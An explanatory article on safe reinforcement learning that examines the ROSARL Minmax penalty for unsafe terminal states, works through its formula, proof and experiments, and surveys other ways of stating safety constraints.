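# Safe reinforcement learning beyond penalties on terminal states

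## What is a terminal-state penalty, and what did its authors leave open?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent observes the result and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain harms. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define its goal as maximising cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints, both in training and in deployment.

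A terminal-state penalty is a large negative reward that the designer gives when something unsafe happens, ending the attempt at the same time. It is one of the simplest tools for safe reinforcement learning and a common one, but the size of the penalty is usually an expert's guess. In 2023 a group at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg proposed deriving it from the structure of the problem instead, and called the approach ROSARL, for reward-only safe reinforcement learning. In *ROSARL*, a workshop poster on the work, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) ask whether a single reward number is enough to solve tasks safely. They answer yes, under conditions that take some vocabulary to state.

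### The robot and the lava

In a simple example, a robot moves on a grid of squares. One square is the goal, several others are lava, and the floor is slippery, so the robot occasionally slides in a direction it did not choose.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (here, the squares), a set of actions (north, south, east, west), the probability of landing in each state after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state includes everything about the past that helps predict the future. The probability that the robot lands in a given square depends only on its present square and its move, not on the route it took to get there. If its wheels slipped more as they wore down, the state would also have to include the wear.

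A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Because the floor is slippery, the same policy can produce different returns, so an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. At γ = 1 there is no discounting, so a fall into lava on the hundredth step counts as much as a fall on the first.

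An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and a state in which the episode ends is a terminal state. The goal square and the lava squares are all terminal here. Mathematicians also call such a state absorbing, because they treat the robot as staying in it forever and collecting a reward of zero at every step. This doesn't change the return, and it lets them use the same formulas for tasks that end and tasks that don't.

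Without discounting, the return can become infinite if the episode never ends. The theory of the stochastic shortest path problem deals with this. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, describes the problem as a control task with an absorbing, cost-free destination, which the controller tries to reach at the least expected cost. (In that literature, a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. In safe reinforcement learning, the word has a narrower sense, explained below.) *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (2020) defines a policy as proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every state. The usual assumptions are that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy incurs an infinite cost from at least one state. Under assumptions of this kind, according to *Suboptimality Bounds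 for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012), an optimal policy exists and is proper.

The assumption about infinite costs is needed to rule out policies that never terminate. If the robot loses one point per step, circling forever has a return of minus infinity, so no optimal policy does it. But when steps have no cost, a robot that never moves has a return of zero. Zero is the best return available if the goal is worth little and the lava penalty is large, so the robot stays where it is. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* adds a small positive cost to every step, which gives every improper policy an infinite cost from some state without changing which policies are proper.

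Reaching the "destination" can mean success or failure. The goal square and the lava can share a single terminal state, with different rewards for entering it. A policy that drives the robot straight into the lava is therefore proper, because "proper" means only that the episode is guaranteed to end.

### A penalty in the reward, or a cost beside it

Suppose the robot has two routes. The short one runs along the edge of the lava, takes 4 steps on average and ends in the lava one time in ten. The long one takes 12 steps and ends in the lava one time in fifty. Each step earns −1, the goal earns 0, and the lava earns −p, where p is the size of the penalty. The expected returns are

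short route: −4 − 0.10p

long route: −12 − 0.02p

and they are equal at p = 100. With a smaller penalty the optimal policy takes the short route; with a larger one it takes the long route. Now let the errand become urgent, so that each step earns −2. The routes break even at p = 200. A designer who had settled on 150 has a careful robot before the change and a reckless one after it, although the lava, the floor and the penalty are all the same as they were.

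This is why Nangue Tasse and colleagues, in ROSARL, look for a penalty that does not depend on the task. Their Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty on unsafe states that makes the optimal policies safe whatever the task rewards, provided the rewards stay within known bounds. Choosing a huge penalty as a precaution can make learning take longer.

The other usual way to ask for safety is to leave harm out of the reward and measure it with a second signal, the cost, which might be 1 whenever the robot enters the lava and 0 otherwise. The designer then asks for the highest expected reward among the policies whose expected total cost stays within a limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. If the limit in the example is 0.05 per episode, the best policy chooses between the two routes at random, taking the short one with probability 3/8, which makes the expected cost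 exactly 0.05. No policy meets a limit of zero, because even the long route fails one time in fifty. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that some policy meets the limits, so in practice whoever sets them needs some idea of how much safety is attainable.

Much of the penalty's appeal is practical. It needs no second signal, and because the agent still maximises one number, it works with any ordinary learning algorithm. Many constrained methods must also learn and adjust a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on a separate safety signal that rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) promote their latest algorithm on these grounds in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, saying that it changes only the rewards the agent perceives, works with any base algorithm, and adds no settings for the designer to tune.

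Nangue Tasse and colleagues also object that earlier work usually allows a large total cost, such as 25, and that its methods generally fail to minimise the probability of harm when the limit is zero. This is an objection to a common choice of limit and to some algorithms more than to limits themselves. A limit above zero suits harms that are tolerable in small amounts, such as scuffed wheels, but makes little sense for lava. Researchers who work with constraints have a method for that case too. Kushwaha and colleagues note that one can encode a rule against any violation at any step by sending every violation to an absorbing failure state with a heavy penalty. That is a terminal-state penalty, and the ROSARL proposal in effect tries to specify how large it should be.

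### What counts as safe

In ROSARL, a policy is safe if, from every starting state, it has the lowest attainable probability of ending the episode in an unsafe state. In symbols, π is safe if for every state s and every other proper policy π′

P(ends unsafe | s, π) ≤ P(ends unsafe | s, π′).

The definition doesn't require the probability to be zero. Of the two routes above, the long one is the safe policy, and it still destroys one robot in fifty. If the robot starts on a ledge between two lava squares and can survive at best six times in ten, then a policy that loses it four times in ten is safe from that square. "Safe" is relative to what is possible in the environment, and the definition doesn't cover whether anyone should switch on a robot that faces such odds.

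Which routes are safe therefore also depends on the floor. When the floor isn't slippery, the short route carries no risk, so both routes are safe and the agent can take the faster one, but on a slippery floor only the long route is safe. Nangue Tasse and colleagues observed this in their lava gridworld, where the agent learned the short or the long path depending on how noisy its movements were.

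The definition ranks policies by risk first, and by task reward only among those with equal risk. If the example had a third route that took a thousand steps and lowered the risk from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent, only that route would count as safe. A penalty large enough to enforce this definition would make the robot take it, though many designers would not accept so long a route for so small a reduction in risk.

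Standing still is another complication. A robot that never moves never touches the lava, but it also never ends the episode, so it is left out of the comparison, which covers only proper policies. On a real site, stopping is often the best thing a machine can do. If the designer allows for this with a "shut down" action that ends the episode harmlessly, the lowest attainable risk in the example drops to zero, every crossing of the slippery floor becomes unsafe, and the robot ought to shut down at once. Giving up the task here is consistent with Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that their agents still achieve the task when doing so does not compromise safety.

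### What the ROSARL group left open

The researchers name two limitations. The larger is that their method applies only to unsafe states that are terminal, and so only to tasks that fit naturally into the form of a stochastic shortest path problem. They accept that this may exclude some of the settings that people study as safe reinforcement learning.

The restriction shows in their experiments, which modify Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a target among hazards. In the original version, a robot that runs into a hazard carries on. The group's public code, *rosarl* by geraudnt, includes versions of the tasks in which the episode ends at the unsafe state, with a switch that restores the original behaviour. Ending the episode is realistic for a hazard like lava, where the robot has no further decisions to make, but it is a convenience for a hazard like a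 vase, because a robot that bumps into one can drive on and may bump into another.

The researchers give two reasons why their approach may extend to other settings. One is that the penalty depends on two quantities, the diameter and the controllability, that describe the whole decision process, not just its terminal states. The diameter is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. The controllability measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely. The suggestion is reasonable but weakly supported, because both quantities still refer to the end of an episode. In a task that never ends, the diameter has no finite value and "ending safely" has no meaning, so both quantities would have to be replaced.

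The other reason is that a known conversion turns a discounted problem into a stochastic shortest path problem, and the researchers think it is promising to look for counterparts of their results in settings that are equivalent in theory. The conversion is sound, and *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* uses it to produce a problem in which all policies are proper, with the familiar convergence results for discounted problems as a special case. The conversion preserves each policy's expected return, but ROSARL defines safety in terms of the probability of harm, and showing that the conversion also preserves safety takes a further argument.

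The researchers' second limitation is that every unsafe state counts as equally bad, and as bad as possible. They say this leads to very risk-averse policies, since breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. They propose multiplying the Minmax penalty by a weight for each kind of harm, so that the robot passes close to the hazard when the weight is small and takes the long way round when it is large. This would give designers some control, but weights below one lose the penalty's guarantee. The Minmax penalty is by definition the smallest that works for all task rewards within the bounds, so if it is halved, the optimal policy for some task will accept more risk than it has to, which may be what the designer wants for vases.

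The group's 2026 paper describes a penalty for "unsafe transitions", which could include cases where a robot is harmed and keeps driving. In their abstract, Nangue Tasse and colleagues support the method with experiments in continuous control, but such experiments cannot show that the original guarantee holds when the episode continues after an unsafe transition.

The question remains much as the group left it in 2023. Can a designer still ensure the safest attainable behaviour by putting a penalty of known size in the reward when the agent discounts the future, when it continues after reaching an unsafe state, when the safety rule applies to a whole run (such as a limit on total radiation dose), or when the aim is to keep an average under a limit? A positive answer may require a different description of the state or a different definition of "safe", and for some problems no finite penalty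 may be large enough.

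## How large must the penalty be?

The long route past the lava takes 8 more steps than the short one, which loses 8 points of task reward, and it lowers the probability of ending in the lava by 0.08. The two routes therefore break even at a penalty of 8 / 0.08 = 100, and the long route is better only if the penalty is larger. A similar ratio gives the required penalty in any task that is certain to end.

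### The general inequality

Fix a starting state. For any policy π, let J(π) be the expected task return, which is the sum of all rewards apart from the penalty, and let q(π) be the risk, which is the probability of ending in an unsafe state. With a penalty of size p, the agent's expected return is

J(π) − p·q(π).

Now compare a safe policy σ with a riskier policy π. The agent prefers σ when J(σ) − p·q(σ) is greater than J(π) − p·q(π), which rearranges to

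p > [J(π) − J(σ)] / [q(π) − q(σ)].

The numerator is the task reward that the agent gains by accepting more risk, and the denominator is the extra risk. A penalty that has to work against every risky policy must allow for the largest gain and the smallest extra risk, so it is enough that

p > (largest possible difference in task return) / (risk gap).

The risk gap is the smallest positive difference between a policy's risk and the lowest attainable risk. If the inequality holds from every starting state, no unsafe policy can be optimal, because a safe one would have a higher return.

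With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies (policies that always take the same action in the same state), so the smallest positive difference exists and the bound is finite. Policies that choose actions at random can have a risk arbitrarily close to the lowest, but the argument still holds because their returns are averages over the returns of deterministic policies and so cannot exceed the best of them. When there are infinitely many deterministic policies, the differences can be arbitrarily small, and then there may be no finite penalty that is large enough.

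The smaller the difference in risk between two routes, the larger the penalty needed to make the agent choose the safer one. The third route from the earlier example takes a thousand steps and has a 1.9 per cent risk of disaster. It takes 988 more steps than the long route and lowers the probability of disaster by 0.001, so the agent will take it only if the penalty exceeds 988,000. Without this route, a penalty of 100 was enough, although the lava was just as harmful. The general inequality gives a slightly higher figure, 996,000, because it combines the largest difference in steps (against the short route) with the smallest difference in risk (against the long one).

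### ROSARL's formula

Nangue Tasse and colleagues calculate the Minmax penalty from the reward bounds, R_MIN and R_MAX, and quantities taken from the environment. They cannot use the actual difference in task return because the penalty has to work for every task.

The diameter, D, stands in for the length of the episode:

D = max over states s and policies π of E[steps until the episode ends].

The controllability, C, stands in for the risk gap:

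C = min over pairs of different policies π₁, π₂ of max over states s of |P(ends safely | s, π₁) − P(ends safely | s, π₂)|.

In words, each pair of policies has a starting state from which their chances of ending safely differ most, and this quantity is the smallest of those differences across all pairs. Both definitions cover only deterministic, proper policies. Without that restriction, D would be infinite, since a robot that moves with probability one in a million per step still finishes eventually.

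The Minmax penalty is then, as a reward,

R̄_MIN = min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX)·D/C}.

R̄_MIN is negative, and its size is normally (R_MAX − R_MIN)·D/C. This is the general inequality with a bound on the return difference as the numerator and C as the denominator. Under the 2023 theorem, whatever the task rewards are, every optimal policy is safe if the rewards for entering unsafe states are all below R̄_MIN, and unsafe if they are all above it.

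The proof of the first half is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the penalty is larger than the formula requires, and yet some optimal policy π* is unsafe. Let σ be a safe policy, and let s be the state from which the risks of the two differ most.
2. By the definition of C, the risk of π* from s exceeds that of σ by at least C.
3. Since π* is optimal, its return from s is at least that of σ. It pays at least p·C more in expected penalties, so it must earn at least p·C more in task reward.
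4. Since p is greater than (R_MAX − R_MIN)·D/C, the extra task reward must be greater than (R_MAX − R_MIN)·D.
5. But no policy takes more than D steps on average. The task return of π* is therefore at most R_MAX·D, that of σ is at least R_MIN·D, and the difference cannot be as large as step 4 requires.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues use the same idea but arrange the terms differently, so their contradiction is that an optimal policy would earn more than R_MAX on every step of the longest possible episode.

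Step 5 holds only if R_MAX is zero or more, because otherwise a long episode at R_MAX per step is not the best possible outcome. If every step earns −1, including the step onto the goal, then R_MIN and R_MAX are both −1 and their difference is zero. The formula then gives a penalty of −1, the same as for an ordinary step, so the robot would take the short route along the lava. Choosing bounds that include zero fixes this, and the group's algorithm does so by starting both bounds at zero.

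The definition of C also needs a repair because, taken literally, it compares every pair of different policies, including pairs with equal risk. Suppose a robot on a dry floor can go left or right around a wall with no risk either way. These are different policies with equal risk, so C is zero and the formula divides by zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that C is 1 in a deterministic task, which is true only if we ignore such pairs.

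Replacing C with the risk gap solves the problem, since the gap compares each policy with the safest one and ignores ties. The proof needs no changes because it only compares unsafe policies with safe ones. The gap can also give a smaller penalty. If three routes have risks of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.11, then C is 0.01, the difference between the two riskier routes, while the gap is 0.08. The penalty based on C is eight times as large as necessary because it distinguishes between two routes that the agent should not take anyway.

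*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives the bound for discounted tasks from the same kind of comparison between safe and unsafe actions, but the bound has a different form.

### The chain-walk example

Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the formula with a task that has only four states. The agent starts at s₀. One neighbour, s₁, is an unsafe terminal state. The other, s₂, leads to the goal, s₃. Each move earns −1. Action a₁ leads to s₂ with probability 1 − x and to s₁ with probability x, and action a₂ has these probabilities the other way round. From s₂, either action reaches the goal with probability 1 − x and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. (The paper writes p for x, but p is already the size of the penalty.)

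At x = 0 nothing is random. Action a₁ reaches the goal in two steps, for a return of −2, and action a₂ goes straight into the unsafe state. The agent prefers the goal only if the penalty for the unsafe state is greater than 2. Since D = 2, C = 1 and the rewards lie between −1 and 0, the formula gives −2, which matches this threshold exactly.

The threshold for other values of x takes a short calculation that is not in the paper. From s₂ the agent needs 1/(1 − x) steps on average to reach the goal. Landing in s₂ therefore costs 1 + 1/(1 − x) points in all, and landing in s₁ costs p. Both actions lead to one or the other, so the agent prefers the action that makes s₁ less likely exactly when

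p > 1 + 1/(1 − x).

At x = 0.25 this is about 2.33. The diameter is still 2, since a₁ takes 1 + 0.75 × 4/3 = 2 steps on average, and the controllability is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The formula gives −4, so the penalty is sufficient but larger than necessary.

| x | D | C | Penalty size from the formula | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 |
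| 0.45 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 2.82 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 11 |

(The values of C leave out the policies that differ only in their action at s₂, as the paper does. Otherwise C would be zero throughout.)

The formula overestimates the threshold most near x = 0.5, where it goes to infinity while the exact threshold is only 3. The two actions hardly differ in risk or task return there, and these small differences cancel in the exact ratio. The formula goes to infinity because it keeps the numerator at its worst case while the denominator shrinks.

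Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties based on D alone and on C alone in the same example. D alone did worst, so they suggested that controllability may be the more important of the two. The exact thresholds explain both results. The penalty from D alone is too small for every x above zero. The penalty from C alone is large enough near x = 0.5, but only because 1/C becomes very large there, even though the task does not require a large penalty.

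The second half of the theorem is false. At x = 0.25, a reward of −3 for the unsafe state is above the threshold of −4, so the theorem implies that the optimal policy is unsafe. But the expected return of a₁ is −1.75 − 0.25 × 3 = −2.5, and that of a₂ is about −0.58 − 0.75 × 3 = −2.83, so the agent chooses a₁, the safe action. The claim can also fail without randomness if the reward for reaching the goal is large. If that reward is 10, the agent heads for the goal at x = 0 with no special penalty, although the formula gives a threshold of −22.

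The published proof of this half contains a sign error. The smaller side of an inequality is the other policy's extra risk multiplied by (R_MIN − R_MAX)·D/C, which cannot be positive. Two steps later, the proof replaces this with (R_MAX − R_MIN)·D, which is positive. This is invalid because the inequality may no longer hold once its smaller side increases. A weaker claim, that for any smaller penalty *some* task within the bounds has an unsafe optimal policy, is also false. With x = 0.25 and rewards between −1 and 0, the worst-case rewards give the move to s₂ a reward of 0 under a₂ and a negative reward under a₁, which raises the threshold only to about 2.83. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the required penalty, not its exact size.

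### The 2024 revision and the problem of computing D

On their 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues accordingly no longer equate the Minmax penalty with the formula. Instead, they use diameter and controllability to give a lower and an upper bound on it. The poster also contains two new theorems: an agent can learn D and C to convergence by policy evaluation (working out what each policy achieves) in any controllable environment, and estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard. No known method solves an NP-hard problem efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

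The two theorems are compatible because convergence can take any amount of time. A small grid with 20 squares and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies.

D alone is hard to compute. In a deterministic environment, a policy that visits the same state twice loops forever, so a proper policy never repeats a state. D is then the length of the longest path that reaches a terminal state without repeating a state, and finding such a path is a well-known NP-hard problem.

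D can also be very large, because it covers policies that no sensible agent would follow. For example, suppose a corridor has a dead end and, three squares away, a terminal state. On a quarter of its moves, the robot slips in one of four directions at random. A policy that always drives towards the dead end is still proper, because slips eventually carry the robot to the terminal state, but this takes about 3,200 steps on average. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, the formula then gives a penalty of about 3,500 before the division by C.

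None of this is necessary when the task is known. An optimal agent doesn't waste time, so the numerator can be the best task return of any policy minus the best task return of a safe policy. Both returns can be found by solving ordinary planning problems. The formula's larger penalty provides a guarantee for every task within the bounds, including tasks that the designer hasn't thought of yet.

### Learning the penalty from value estimates

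D and C are impractical to estimate, so the group's algorithm instead uses value estimates, which most learning algorithms already keep. A value estimate, V(s), is the agent's current guess at the expected return from state s. Nangue Tasse and colleagues observe that R_MIN·D is roughly the lowest value a state can have and R_MAX·D roughly the highest, so (R_MIN − R_MAX)·D is roughly V_MIN − V_MAX. They drop C, which they take to be 1 in a deterministic environment where the safe goal is reachable. The algorithm starts with R_MIN, R_MAX, V_MIN and V_MAX at zero and does the following after every move:

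1. It records the new reward, and updates R_MIN and R_MAX if the reward is the lowest or highest so far.
2. It lowers V_MIN if the value estimate of the current state, or R_MIN, is below it, and raises V_MAX in the same way.
3. It sets the penalty to V_MIN − V_MAX, or to R_MIN if that is lower.
4. If the agent has just entered an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with this penalty.
5. It passes the move and the reward to the underlying learning algorithm, which updates the policy and the value estimates as usual.

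When the agent falls into the lava, the penalty lowers the value estimates of nearby states. This can lower V_MIN, which makes the next penalty larger. Nangue Tasse and colleagues rely on this feedback loop to make up for the missing C in noisy environments.

It makes up for it only in part, as a rough calculation shows. Let J be the task return and q the risk from the worst state that the agent visits. When the estimates settle, the value of that state is J − q·p, and the algorithm sets p to V_MAX minus this value. Solving for p gives

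p = (V_MAX − J)/(1 − q).

Noise increases the learned penalty through the factor 1/(1 − q), but the theory requires division by the risk gap. If the worst state in the two-route example is the start of the long route, with J = −12, q = 0.02 and V_MAX = 0, the learned penalty is about 12 and the required penalty is 100, so the agent takes the short route along the lava. To learn a penalty of 100 at the same J, the agent would have to visit a state where its chance of ending in the lava was at least 88 per cent.

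Exploration may well take the agent to such states. If the robot is already sliding towards the lava and cannot stop, q is 1 and the equation has no solution. In an undiscounted task, the penalty then grows for as long as the agent keeps getting into that position. V_MIN and V_MAX are also a running minimum and maximum, so an extreme estimate early in training affects the penalty permanently. The final penalty therefore depends on which states the agent visited during training, and the theorem does not guarantee that the penalty is large enough.

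Nangue Tasse and colleagues keep this rule in their 2026 paper. Their abstract does not specify whether "unsafe transitions" must end the episode. The phrase is not evidence of a more general theorem, because the 2024 poster used the same phrase for moves into unsafe terminal states.

### What the ROSARL experiments found

The 2023 experiments cover one small grid and two continuous control tasks, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues report the results as curves, without tables.

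The lava gridworld has one goal, one lava square and a wall to get around. The reward is −0.1 for each step and 1 for reaching the goal. The robot takes a random action on a quarter of its moves. It learns with Q-learning, which keeps a value estimate for every action in every state. The text gives 10,000 episodes, but the plots extend to 100,000. The results are averages over 70 runs.

Among fixed penalties between 0 and −5, small ones produced unsafe policies, and training took longer to converge with large ones. The learned penalty gave a low failure rate with a moderate training time. When the group set the probability of a random action to 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the agent learned larger penalties in the noisier versions, with plotted values roughly between −1.25 and −2.75. With this range of rewards, the formula gives a penalty of magnitude greater than 3 once any policy takes three steps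 to finish, so the agent behaved well with a smaller penalty than the theorem covers. The theorem's penalty has to be large enough for every task within the bounds, so a smaller one can be enough for a single task.

PointGoal1-Hard is one of the group's modified Safety Gym tasks. A simple robot drives across a plane to a goal among hazards, and the collision that ends an episode earns −1. The base algorithm is Trust Region Policy Optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. The group compared four versions:

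- plain TRPO;
- TRPO with the learned penalty;
- TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier on a separate cost;
- Constrained Policy Optimisation, which keeps the expected cost under a limit while it improves the policy.

The cost limit for the two constrained methods was zero, the best setting the group found for them. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps. The three baselines collected high returns in short episodes that often ended in a collision. The version with the learned penalty had far fewer collisions and still reached its goals, but its returns were lower. The paper reports 10 runs with different seeds (the starting points for the random number generator), but the instructions for reproducing the experiments in *geraudnt/rosarl* list three seeds, 0, 10 and 20.

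This is decent evidence that the learned penalty is better than −1 and than two constrained methods as the group ran them. It is weaker evidence for the method of choosing the penalty's size, because the comparison doesn't include TRPO with a larger fixed penalty, such as −10 or −50, and so can't separate the benefit of estimating the penalty from the benefit of having a large one. The task also fits the theory poorly. When the robot reaches the goal, a new goal appears and the episode continues, so an episode can end only in a collision or at the time limit. If the time limit counts as a safe ending, a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps makes D equal to 1,000.

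The third task, Pillar, has a single large hazard between the robot and the goal. The group ran only their own method on it, with 5 seeds, and varied the noise as in the gridworld. The noise had little effect on failures or returns. The group concludes that the learned penalty is robust to noise when the hazards are simple. The robot has plenty of room to drive around one pillar, so the result may not extend to crowded layouts.

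### What an oversized penalty costs

Large penalties can slow learning, so a designer needs a formula for the penalty instead of using a million every time. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' evidence for the slower learning comes from the chain-walk and the lava gridworld.

Sampling noise is a reason to expect the effect elsewhere. Suppose two routes carry the same one-in-fifty risk of disaster, but one is 8 steps shorter. The penalty p should make no difference to the choice between them. But an agent that learns from sampled episodes gets returns with a standard deviation of about 0.14p because of the occasional disaster. At p = 150 this is 21 points, and a few dozen episodes will reveal the difference of 8. At p = 15,000 it is 2,100 points. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the penalty, so the agent needs ten thousand times as many to learn which route is shorter.

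More recently, Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal around two pillars whose size and exact position it could not observe. Collisions did not end the episode. The arm could pass through a pillar, but it received a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside. Hao then retrained it with the penalty raised to 5 and to 10, 25 and 50 times the original, and tested each policy on pillars wider than those in training. Another version kept the small penalty and added a potential field, an extra penalty that starts within 8 centimetres of a pillar and grows as the arm gets closer.

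| Reward | Seeds | Clearance (mm) | Safe success, training radius (30 mm) | Safe success, 40 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Penalty 0.2 and potential field | 30 | 47.9 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

("Safe success" is the share of episodes in which the arm reaches the goal without touching a pillar.)

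The arm still learned with the larger penalties. At the training radius, the penalty of 10 reduced collisions from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent of episodes, while the success rate stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that a heavy penalty generally ruins training. However, Hao tested nothing above 10 and suggests that a very large penalty might outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

The larger penalties mostly failed to make the agent keep a margin around the pillar. The collision penalty is zero at every distance outside the pillar, and each step lowers the return, so the best path passes close to the surface. When the pillar is wider than in training, that path goes through it. The Minmax penalty has the same limit because its guarantee covers only the environment that determines D and C, not one with wider obstacles.

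The potential field produced a margin, but the results were sensitive to its weight. When Hao doubled the weight, 3 of 10 seeds never learned to reach the goal. Penalizing all the space around an obstacle interferes with learning at a lower weight than penalizing contact alone, perhaps because the agent has to cross some of that space to complete its task.

In preliminary runs Hao did let collisions end the episode, and without the potential field the arm ended up colliding in every episode. Hao treats this as a failure to learn and does not test the cause, but the general inequality points to a possible one. At the default weights, an arm that hasn't yet found the goal loses 0.05 per step plus its distance from the goal, or more than 5 points over a full episode of 100 steps. A collision subtracts only 0.2 and ends these losses. The penalty is therefore too small for this arm, even if it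 would be large enough for one that already knew how to reach the goal. It is unknown whether a penalty of 5 or 10 would have stopped the arm from learning to collide, because Hao raised the penalty only in runs where the arm could carry on after a collision.

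## Which safe reinforcement learning problems fall outside the result?

The ROSARL theorem does not cover Hao's robot arm task, because the arm could touch a pillar and carry on. Other tasks fall outside the theorem because they discount future rewards or because their safety rules concern something other than an episode's final state.

### What the result assumes

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

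- Returns are undiscounted. Nangue Tasse and colleagues write their proof with a discount factor γ but leave it off the reward for the final step, which is correct only if γ = 1. With a smaller γ, the penalty acts on the discounted risk, in which late violations count for less.
- A violation ends the episode. The agent then pays the penalty at most once, and the expected penalty is p times the probability of a violation. If a robot can hit a vase and drive on, the expected penalty is p times the expected number of hits.
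- The final state shows whether a violation occurred. This is true of lava but not of a total radiation dose, because two robots can stop on the same square after very different doses.
- The aim is the lowest attainable probability of a violation, not a permitted level. Under the 5 per cent limit in the two-route example, the best policy sometimes takes the short route, but with a penalty above 100 the robot never does.
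- There are finitely many deterministic policies, which keeps the risk gap positive. A robot that can steer at any angle has infinitely many. On their 2024 poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues separate the experiments that satisfy their theoretical assumptions from those that don't, and the continuously moving robots of Safety Gym don't satisfy this one.

Discounting and continuous steering can occur in any task, whatever its safety rule, but the other three assumptions depend on how the designer states the rule.

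### Ways to state a limit on harm

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define seven common formulations and work out how they are related. In all seven, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy a safety constraint. Most of the formulations use a nonnegative cost cₜ at each step t of an episode, which runs from step 0 to step H. Wachi and colleagues discount the rewards, and in some formulations the costs as well, but they note that the main ideas extend to undiscounted tasks. The formulas below omit discounting.

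The most popular formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which limits the expected total cost:

maximise J(π) subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ b.

Here b is the limit, and J(π) is the expected task return, as before. If the cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the total cost is the number of steps the agent spends in unsafe states. Wachi and colleagues list this case as a separate formulation.

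Limiting the average cost is appealing partly because costs add up in the same way as rewards, so algorithms can treat them alike. But such a limit still allows individual runs with high costs. For example, a robot limited to an average of 5 units of radiation per run could absorb nothing in half of its runs and 10 units in the other half.

A state-wise limit applies at every step. It can hold on average or with certainty:

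E[cₜ] ≤ bₜ for every t

P(cₜ ≤ bₜ) = 1 for every t.

The limit bₜ may be constant or change over time, as a speed limit does during a drive. The stricter version suits harms where even one breach is unacceptable. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a drone that must stay within a range of altitudes and a chemical plant where excessive pressure could cause an explosion.

A designer can also require the total cost to stay within the limit on every run:

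P(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_H ≤ b) = 1.

The robot that absorbs 10 units in half of its runs breaks this rule when b = 5, although its average is acceptable.

A limit on the probability of harm allows a few runs to fail:

P(at least one of the states s₀, …, s_H is unsafe) ≤ δ.

Control theorists call this a joint chance constraint. "Joint" means that δ covers the whole run, which matters because small risks accumulate. An independent risk of one in a thousand at each of 100 steps becomes about 9.5 per cent over the run. Kushwaha and colleagues mention spacecraft landings, where δ is the acceptable probability of a crash.

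Such a limit takes no account of how bad the failures are, and limits on tail risk fill this gap. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share α of runs:

CVaR_α(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_H) ≤ b.

Wachi and colleagues compare seven kinds of limit, but they don't include a limit on the average loss in the worst cases, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe. Such a limit can distinguish between two funds with the same overall average loss. If one fund loses 500 in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others, while another loses 5 every year, both lose an average of 5 a year. Over the worst 1 per cent of years, however, the first loses 500 and the second loses 5. Wachi and colleagues also leave out limits on the variance of the return, requirements that the agent can always get back to its starting state, and rules in formal or natural language.

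The choice of formulation also affects whether an agent can be safe during training. The ROSARL theorem describes only optimal policies, and an agent that relies on a penalty has to fall into lava to learn about it. Wachi and colleagues list representative algorithms for each formulation, with their guarantees. Among the algorithms that learn by acting in the environment under a limit on expected total cost, only DOPE guarantees safety during training. Nearly all the algorithms for a fixed limit that must hold with certainty at every step guarantee it.

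### Which limits convert into which

For Wachi and colleagues, one formulation converts into another if every limit in the original has a counterpart that exactly the same policies satisfy. A weaker relation is conservative approximation, in which every policy that meets the new limit also meets the original one, though the new limit may exclude some acceptable policies. They report these results:

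- A limit on the expected number of steps in unsafe states is a special case of a limit on expected total cost, and both convert into limits on the expected cost at each step.
- A limit on the total cost of every run converts into limits that hold with certainty at each step, and these may change with time. A fixed limit at each step is a special case of the same formulation.
- A limit on the expected number of steps in unsafe states, without discounting, is a conservative approximation of a limit on the probability of ever entering one.

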